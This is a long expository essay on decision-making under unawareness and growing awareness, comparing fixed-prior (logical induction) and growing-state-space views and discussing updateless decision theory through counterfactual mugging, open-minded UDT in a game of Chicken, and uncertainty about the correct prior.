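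Grant and Quiggin therefore let him reach the conclusion by induction. He remembers occasions on which he had not yet thought of something that he knows about now, so "there is something I am unaware of" was true each time. They count a claim as supported if he believes it was true on at least one past occasion and does not believe it was false on any. This is a weak standard, and a single discovery is enough to meet it here because he can never believe this claim false. The support shows only that he should take the claim seriously as a possibility.

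A person can also infer from other people's oversights that he has probably overlooked something himself. If he sees that others have overlooked things he has thought of, he has reason to suspect that they have thought of things he has overlooked. Grant and Quiggin apply this to the sale of the firm, whose buyer had overlooked a possible lawsuit and whose owner had overlooked a possible innovation. Each believes that the other has overlooked something that would make the trade a loss for the other. By symmetry, each has some support for believing that he has overlooked something that would make the trade a loss for himself. An observer who had thought of both the lawsuit and the innovation would know that this is true of both.

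Grant and Quiggin suggest that a player may follow a rule of not acting when such a warning has support. If either party follows the rule, the sale does not take place. One advantage is that neither party needs a probability for what he has overlooked. But the rule would also give people a reason to refuse many good trades, because most people have at some time noticed something that a trading partner had missed.

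Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, use numbers instead. Their agent chooses actions on the basis of the causal models she has thought of. She also suspects that an action might lead to something that none of her models can explain. She gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of such a surprise, and she gives surprises in general a value v*. The value of an action is then

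ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the value of a if no such surprise occurs).

Suppose an unfamiliar action would be worth 4 to an agent without a surprise and has a 30% chance of producing one. If v*, the value she assigns to a surprise, is 5, the action is worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.3. She would choose it over a familiar action worth 4.2 but not over one worth 6. If v* were 12, the unfamiliar action would be worth 6.4, and she would prefer it to both. Halpern and colleagues observe that the unfamiliar becomes attractive only when the known options are poor, which holds here as long as v* is modest.

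The agent has to supply ξ, v* and a rule for revising ξ as she gains experience. She could use Grant and Quiggin's induction to conclude that ξ should be above 0, but not that it should be a specific value such as 0.3. Logical induction does better, since its reasoner can learn a rate of surprise from its own record. This gives the fixed-prior view a useful account of how often new ideas will arrive, at least for ideas the language can already express. But a record of prices doesn't supply v*, because the value of a surprise depends on what the agent wants.

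### What makes an idea arrive

A failure cannot bring a trader into the market any sooner, but it can trigger awareness growth in Halpern and colleagues' model. In their first example, a governor in colonial India considers paying a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes and has not considered that they might breed them. On his model, the result is worth −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he introduces the bounty. People breed cobras, many escape, and the result is worth −5.

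His model gave probability 0 to an increase in the number of snakes, so he cannot conditionalise on it in the ordinary way. Halpern and colleagues therefore give him a conditional probability system. For every set of causal models that evidence might leave open, it specifies what he would believe if the truth lay in that set, even if he had given the set probability 0. When the snakes multiply, he adopts the beliefs that the system specifies for the models that can explain the increase. Halpern and colleagues treat the system as an analyst's description of how he would react, and do not suggest that he held these beliefs beforehand, even unconsciously.

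An observation determines when his awareness grows, but the set of possible models is finite and fixed from the start. A defender of the fixed-prior view could accept nearly all of this. The main difference is that she would give the model with breeding a small positive weight from the beginning.

The other example is an invented tribe that performs a ritual every morning because its members believe the sun would not rise without it. They never miss a day, so they never see anything that contradicts their belief. Adding traders on a fixed schedule has an advantage here, because a trader that bets on the sun rising without the ritual would enter in its turn even though no prediction had failed. But as long as the tribe performs the ritual every day, no observation can settle the bet, so the new idea may not change anyone's mind.

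Sometimes a person learns of a possibility only if someone else chooses to mention it. In Francetich and Schipper's model, a buyer may have overlooked some of a contractor's possible costs. If she has overlooked only high costs, every contractor with such a cost gains by telling her, because otherwise he would get no contract worth accepting. If she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor tells her, even though knowing about them would save her money. Contractors with higher costs would look worse to her if she knew, and a low-cost contractor earns more from terms she designed for a high-cost one.

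She cannot learn from his silence either. In standard models of disclosure, a buyer who knows what a seller could reveal becomes suspicious when the seller does not reveal it. Francetich and Schipper cite later work by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper in which this inference fails, because a buyer who is unaware of what the seller could reveal does not notice that he is withholding it.

Even when events make people aware of new possibilities, they may not make everyone equally aware. In Grant and Quiggin's version of the sale, the parties find out afterwards what happened to the firm. If there was an innovation and no lawsuit, the owner learns of the innovation he had overlooked, while the buyer still has no reason to think of lawsuits.

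A defender can bring some of this into the market. The deductive process could release reports of observations and of what other people have said, and traders could respond to them. The schedule for admitting traders could change too. The proof that no trader exploits the market requires fixed weights and requires every trader to enter eventually, but trader n does not have to enter on day n. If prices have been doing badly, the algorithm could admit the next twenty traders at once. The firm's possible losses would still total at most $2, and a trader that entered later than before would miss only finitely many trades.

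The timing is therefore easy to repair. It is much harder to find a method that leads from a particular failure to an idea that would explain it. When the governor sees more snakes, he needs to think of breeding, but a market that responded by admitting traders 41 to 60 would get whichever programs happened to be in those places. The fixed-prior view allows for a better method of search, but the weights do not supply one, since they determine only how much influence a program has once it is active.

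### New acts and refined values

A logical inductor only makes forecasts, whereas the doctor in Karni and Vierø's model chooses between drugs, and a new drug matters to her because she could prescribe it. The market could include choice if it priced sentences about what each act would lead to and the doctor took the act with the best forecast. But this has the same problem as the ritual. If she never prescribes drug C, no proof or observation settles a bet on what it would have done, so a poor forecast may never improve. The model would also need her to try each available act from time to time, which is easily compatible with the fixed-prior view.

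Values are more difficult. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study people who are uncertain about what they want. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and quarrel over it. At first, each sees only two options, dividing the fruit or fighting for all of it. On reflection, or after talking, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. "Divide the orange" now covers several acts, one of which suits both much better than an ordinary split. In the extreme case of London and Mohseni's bargaining model, where each party cares about only one part of what they are dividing, both get twice as much as before.

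London and Mohseni prove that an agent who loses nothing by thinking should expect to gain by refining her best option before she acts. They assume that her present valuation of the option equals the average valuation she expects after reflection, and that she thinks its versions might differ in value. Suppose she values an act at 10 and expects to find two equally likely versions of it, one worth 14 and the other 6, which average 10. Once she can tell them apart, she can choose the version worth 14, so she expects to gain 4 by thinking first.

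If each round of thinking brings a loss as well as an expected gain, and the expected gains shrink towards 0, she should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the loss. With expected gains of 4, 2 and 1 and a loss of 1.5 per round, she should stop after two rounds, for an expected net gain of 3. Like West's proposal, this rule depends on an estimate, in this case of the value of further thought, and logical induction does not guarantee that the estimate will be accurate on any particular day.

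The condition on averages resembles a property of logical inductors, whose prices come to match their expected future prices. Strict reverse Bayesianism requires an agent to keep all her old probability ratios, but neither of these conditions does. London and Mohseni allow her to find that an act is more or less probable than she had thought, as long as she did not expect the change to go in a particular direction.

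They also offer some support for the fixed-prior view. Their ideal agent has a probability and a utility for everything conceivable, and the agents they study have worked out only a coarse part of these. An entirely new act comes out of a catch-all for acts nobody has considered, so even adding an option counts as dividing an existing one. On this picture, the arborist had a definite utility for receiving the seeds before he thought of separating them from the rest. But the theorem uses only what an ordinary agent expects to find when she reflects, not the ideal agent's probabilities or utilities, so it would hold equally well if reflection created her preferences.

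Whether a market could include refined values depends on what would settle a bet about them. If some program determines what the arborist would value after unlimited reflection, traders could bet on its output as they bet on a distant digit of π. If no program does, they could bet on what he will decide, and the market might learn to predict this well. But he would then be using a forecast of his decision to make that decision, and the forecast would not give him a reason to prefer the seeds.

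## What follows for agents that keep to a policy chosen in advance

For most agents, how a new hypothesis arises matters only if it changes the probability they give the hypothesis. It matters more for an updateless agent, which follows the policy that is best by its prior, whatever it later observes. If conceiving a hypothesis is a kind of learning, such an agent may have to act as though it had never had the idea. Otherwise, it can adopt a new prior and choose its policy again.

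### Paying after the coin has landed

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagines a being called Omega that predicts people perfectly and never lies. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You heard about the game only after the toss, so you could not commit to paying beforehand.

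By the time Omega asks, paying simply loses $100. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent that acts on its current beliefs refuses. An updateless agent pays, although it knows perfectly well that the coin landed tails. A policy is a rule that gives an action for everything the agent might observe, and the best rule here includes paying after tails. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, count this case among the basic motivations for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009.

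They also show that an updateless agent can make ordinary use of evidence. In their variant, Omega asks for $10 after heads and offers $100 after tails. The coin may be biased, and you see some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what you would do after the practice tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. So whether the agent should use a piece of information depends on whether Omega takes it as given when working out what the agent would have done.

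### A digit of π in place of the coin

Omega can also use a digit of π, asking for money if the digit is even and offering it if the digit is odd. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this counterlogical mugging. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues for paying, using the example of an AI that has to write its own successor. The AI cannot compute the millionth digit of π, but the successor can. Deciding whether the successor will pay amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each case a probability of 1/2 should accept.

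The successor still has to hand over the money, even if it finds the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, one commenter argues that this breaks an assumption of updateless reasoning. An agent that sees a coin land learns which of the possible worlds it is in, but a digit of π is the same in every possible world, so learning it changes the agent's view of all of them. The commenter tentatively concludes that the agent should not pay. Another commenter points out that if the digit is odd, there may be no fact about what the agent would do after verifying that it is even.

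*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* holds that an agent too weak to compute the digit should agree to pay. Designing an agent that keeps to such agreements in general is much harder. An agent can write down in advance what to do after heads and after tails, but it cannot list everything a stronger successor might prove. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* calls this one of the central open problems in decision theory and compares it with other cases where a limited agent tries to direct a more powerful one.

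A prior like Solomonoff's does not help, according to *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*. A short program can print the digits of π, but a string that matches π for a long way and then differs needs a longer program. So an agent with this prior that has seen the first digits is already nearly certain of the later ones. If the fixed-prior view refers to this prior, an agent that followed the prior exactly would see no gamble in Omega's offer and would refuse. An agent that pays must be following an earlier, unfinished calculation of it.

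### Alice and the crazy predictor

Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin of the Center on Long-Term Risk ask what an updateless agent should do when its awareness grows. They worry that early artificial general intelligence systems may commit before they have thought of everything relevant. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, so both drivers face pressure to commit quickly.

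In their version, a predictor first swerves or dares, and Alice sees its move before making her own. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor perfectly predicts how she will respond and chooses the move that suits it best, so it dares if her policy is to yield to a dare and swerves if her policy is always to dare.

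A crazy predictor dares whatever Alice's policy is. It may prefer crashing, or it may simply have predicted her wrongly. If p is her prior probability that the predictor is crazy, then

value of daring throughout = −10 × p, and value of yielding to a dare = −1.

Yielding is better when p is above 1/10.

| Prior probability of a crazy predictor | Daring throughout | Yielding to a dare |
|---|---|---|
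| 2% | −0.2 | −1 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 |

At 2%, an updateless Alice dares even after seeing the predictor dare. A normal predictor would have swerved, so she knows she is about to crash. She accepts this because the same policy makes every normal predictor swerve.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to daring throughout and expects the predictor to swerve. The predictor dares, and the surprise makes her think of the hypothesis that it is crazy. A closed-minded agent ignores such a discovery and keeps to its plan. Macé and colleagues find this clearly undesirable. Keeping to the plan is also not always possible, since a newly discovered rule of the game may forbid the planned move.

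An open-minded agent adopts the prior it now thinks it should have started with. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior among those consistent with its past actions. If Alice thinks she should have given the two kinds of predictor equal probabilities, she yields. Macé and colleagues offer equal probabilities only as an unrealistic illustration and leave the choice of prior open. They note that reverse Bayesianism would not settle that choice.

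Open-mindedness can be exploited. A normal predictor can foresee that a dare will make Alice think of crazy predictors and yield, so it dares. Her policy then gets her −1 instead of 0 against a normal predictor, but −1 instead of −10 against a crazy one. If the two are equally likely, the normal predictor's dare lowers her expected payoff by 0.5, while yielding to the crazy one raises it by 4.5. Macé and colleagues also define a version that refuses to revise whenever revising would let others exploit it. In this game that version always dares, which is worth −5 by Alice's new prior. No policy here is both best by the new prior and safe from exploitation, and they prefer the one that is best by the new prior.

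They do not work out how their proposal applies to logical uncertainty or to what they call logical unawareness, though they suggest Pettigrew's account of logical learning as one possible framework.

### Whether the new hypothesis counts as something learned

On the growing-space view, Alice's discovery is compatible with being updateless. She has adopted a new prior without conditionalising on anything, and she follows it as strictly as she followed the first.

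On the fixed-prior view, the prior gave the hypothesis a weight all along, and Alice has learned a logical fact by working it out. An agent that is updateless only about empirical facts would work out the weight and revise its policy. A comment on Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* recommends this approach of relying on the prior about physics but learning about logic. An agent that is also updateless about logical facts, and so pays when Omega uses a digit of π, seems bound to keep daring, because daring looked best before the calculation.

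This conclusion is too quick, because a policy can specify in advance how to respond to the result of a calculation. Suppose that Alice has not yet worked out the weight of some hypothesis about crazy predictors, and thinks it equally likely to be 2% or 50%. Always daring is worth −0.2 if the weight is 2% and −5 if it is 50%, or −2.6 on average. Yielding to a dare is worth −1. If she does the calculation, then dares if the weight is 2% and yields if it is 50%, she gets −0.2 or −1, or −0.6 on average. So even by her beliefs before the calculation, the best policy is to do it and act on the result.

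Unlike in Omega's offer, her payoff if the weight is 50% does not depend on what she would have done if it had been 2%. More generally, according to Demski and colleagues, an updateless agent acts as if it had updated when its choice in one case has a negligible effect on its payoff in the other cases and on the cases' probabilities.

However, this answer works only if Alice allowed from the start for her calculation being unfinished. In the original example she gave the normal predictor probability 1, so she expected to lose nothing by always daring and had no reason to prepare for any other result. An agent that is updateless about logic and mistakes its partial calculation for the whole prior is stuck with the policy it chose.

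A logical inductor has a related difficulty. Demski and colleagues call its early beliefs "terrible", so following the policy that looked best on day 1 would make little sense. The inductor also can't easily plan for its own later thoughts, because the plan has to cover every state of belief it might reach, and a sentence that lists all of a day's prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced by then. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat that adds conditions on beliefs about these long sentences, but further problems remain.

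A defender of the fixed-prior view can answer more directly by exempting logical facts about which prior is correct from the rule against updating. An updateless agent is supposed to follow its prior, so it has to find out what its prior is. On this account, working out the weight of the crazy predictor is like reading one's instructions, so the agent doesn't have to ignore the result.

The exemption gives the right result in Chicken, but Omega can make it costly. Suppose Omega asks Alice for $100 if the weight turns out to be 50%. If it turns out to be 2%, Omega gives her $10,000, provided she would have paid in the other case. Before the calculation, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, just as it was with the coin. An agent that exempts facts about its prior works out that the weight is 50% and refuses to pay. It learns from the same calculation both which prior to follow and how Omega's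 gamble came out, so no rule can exempt the first fact without also exempting the second. A defender can accept the refusal and say that the agent's beliefs before the calculation had no authority. That seems consistent, but it gives up the reason for paying when Omega uses a digit of π, because there too the agent was uncertain only because it hadn't finished a calculation.

### Racing to commit by thinking

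Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier written about races to commit, raised two objections in discussion with Macé and colleagues. First, he doubted that empirical evidence can be cleanly separated from a priori reasoning. Their proposal seems to need this separation, because an agent should disregard the evidence when it reconstructs its prior but use the reasoning. Second, he thought that the race to commit would return even if the two could be separated. Agents are not logically omniscient, so they think of hypotheses gradually, and each can try to influence what the others think of next. If open-minded agents yield once they have thought of a threat, others have a reason to threaten them.

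The reply was that an agent in Alice's position is no worse off than if she had been fully aware from the start. With full awareness, she would have given crazy predictors the same prior and yielded for the same reason, and normal predictors would have exploited that too. On this account, her open-mindedness encourages others only to make her aware of things she would have wanted to know about from the start. According to the reply, nobody knows how to assign priors to logical facts, but this is a problem for every decision theory that relies on such priors.

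Kokotajlo still objected that someone who gives in to threats might also have wanted to give in if they had known of the threat from the start, and people usually count that as a weakness. The reply was that being sure of a threat differs from knowing that crazy predictors are possible. Only the second enters the prior that Alice reconstructs, so a dare should not by itself raise her prior for crazy predictors. Kokotajlo granted that it is probably harder to influence someone's reconstructed prior than their current beliefs, but he wanted to see how much of the problem that would solve.

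Whether Alice dares depends partly on where her prior comes from. Suppose that a fixed rule gives crazy predictors a weight of 1/16. Alice then dares, and a normal predictor foresees this and swerves. If she instead chooses the weight after watching a predictor dare, the dare may push her estimate up to 1/8. She would then swerve, which gives a normal predictor a reason to dare. The fixed-prior view has the advantage of protecting her from this pressure, because she cannot choose the weight. But another universal machine could easily have made the weight 1/8, so the view protects Alice only if she settled on a machine before the game.

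The example also supports Kokotajlo's first doubt. The dare is an empirical event, and it made Alice think of the hypothesis. She can reconstruct her prior without counting the dare as evidence, but she cannot undo its effect on which hypotheses that prior includes. If a different surprise had made her think of a predictor that punishes yielding, she would have reconstructed a different prior and perhaps chosen the opposite policy.

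### Uncertainty about the correct prior

Macé and colleagues let an agent revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives another reason for revising it, which is that the agent may be unsure which prior is correct. The essay opens with a version of Nesov's story in which Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 on the basis of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. The calculation never changes, so an updateless agent pays forever, and it does the same if Omega keeps using the same digit of π. Demski expects many readers to feel at some point that they are wasting money on a world that does not exist.

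His Lizard World example shows how a bad prior can permanently control an updateless agent's choices. The agent initially considers it equally likely that it will be on Earth or in a world of lizards. The lizards reward agents whose policy is to act on what they have learned, and so to refuse Omega on Earth. If the reward is $20,000, then by the agent's prior, refusing is worth half of that, or $10,000, while paying is worth half of $4,950, or $2,475. The agent therefore refuses even when it is on Earth and certain that it will never meet a lizard. A prior broad enough to learn from, such as Solomonoff's, includes many such strange worlds. Some would reward the opposite behaviour, but nothing guarantees that the opposing rewards cancel out.

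One remedy Demski considers, called Eventual Learning, lets the agent delay using its evidence but not ignore it forever. For example, in week 100 it might treat everything it had learned by week 50 as settled and be updateless only about what came later. The agent would pay Omega for a while and then stop. Demski presents this mainly to show that being updateless can conflict with learning, and does not firmly endorse it as a rule. He also sketches a bargain between the two outcomes of the coin. Suppose you have $500, Omega will come five times, and you want to maximize the product of your final wealth after heads and your final wealth after tails. Paying twice does this, leaving you with $20,500 after heads or $300 after tails.

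The main argument comes in a dialogue with a critic who thinks that agents should simply trust their priors. Demski asks him which prior people should give a powerful AI that already has the right goals. The critic says they should give it their own. But people do not know exactly what their prior is. If they had narrowed it down to two candidates, and using the wrong one could lead to catastrophe, they would want the AI to find out which was right and use it. Demski replies that people are in the same position as this AI. They are still working out which prior to use, so they should revise theirs as they learn more about the correct one.

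An ordinary updateless agent can already do some of this. The AI's best policy may be to find out which candidate prior is right and follow it, just as Alice's was to work out the weight and act on it. This policy fails when a candidate prior includes worlds, like the lizards', in which rewards depend on what the AI does elsewhere. Demski's proposal therefore matters most when a strictly updateless agent would refuse to learn.

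Demski describes uncertainty about the "correct" prior as uncertainty about which beliefs "we normatively endorse". The word "correct" may suggest the fixed-prior view, but he does not claim that a defined rule has already settled the matter. Defenders of the fixed-prior and growing-space views can agree that the agent should revise, even if the former treat the uncertainty as unfinished calculation and the latter treat it as a choice still to make.

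The critic objects that an agent that revises is dynamically inconsistent, meaning it will later depart from plans it now considers best. It therefore has a reason to make itself unable to revise. For example, if Alice knew, before thinking of crazy predictors, that a dare would somehow make her yield, she would expect to get −1 instead of 0 and would want to remove her open-mindedness. Macé and colleagues list several circumstances in which an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded, such as when others treat it differently for being open-minded, as in Alice's case.

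Demski answers that reasons which are good according to the prior are good only if the prior is, and that a rational agent could notice this about itself. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* similarly says that being updateless is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximise expected value by a given prior, but that such agents probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they get trapped in bad priors.

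He also replies that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unmodified. He and his colleagues have since sketched such proofs in *Understanding Trust*. The simplest concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, in a world where payoffs depend only on its behaviour, not on how it reaches its decisions. Every policy that includes self-modification has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This strengthens the critic's case, but the proof evaluates every policy by the agent's own prior, so it does not show that the agent should trust that prior. Demski and colleagues have only conjectured that a similar result holds for agents that are still working out the consequences of their beliefs.
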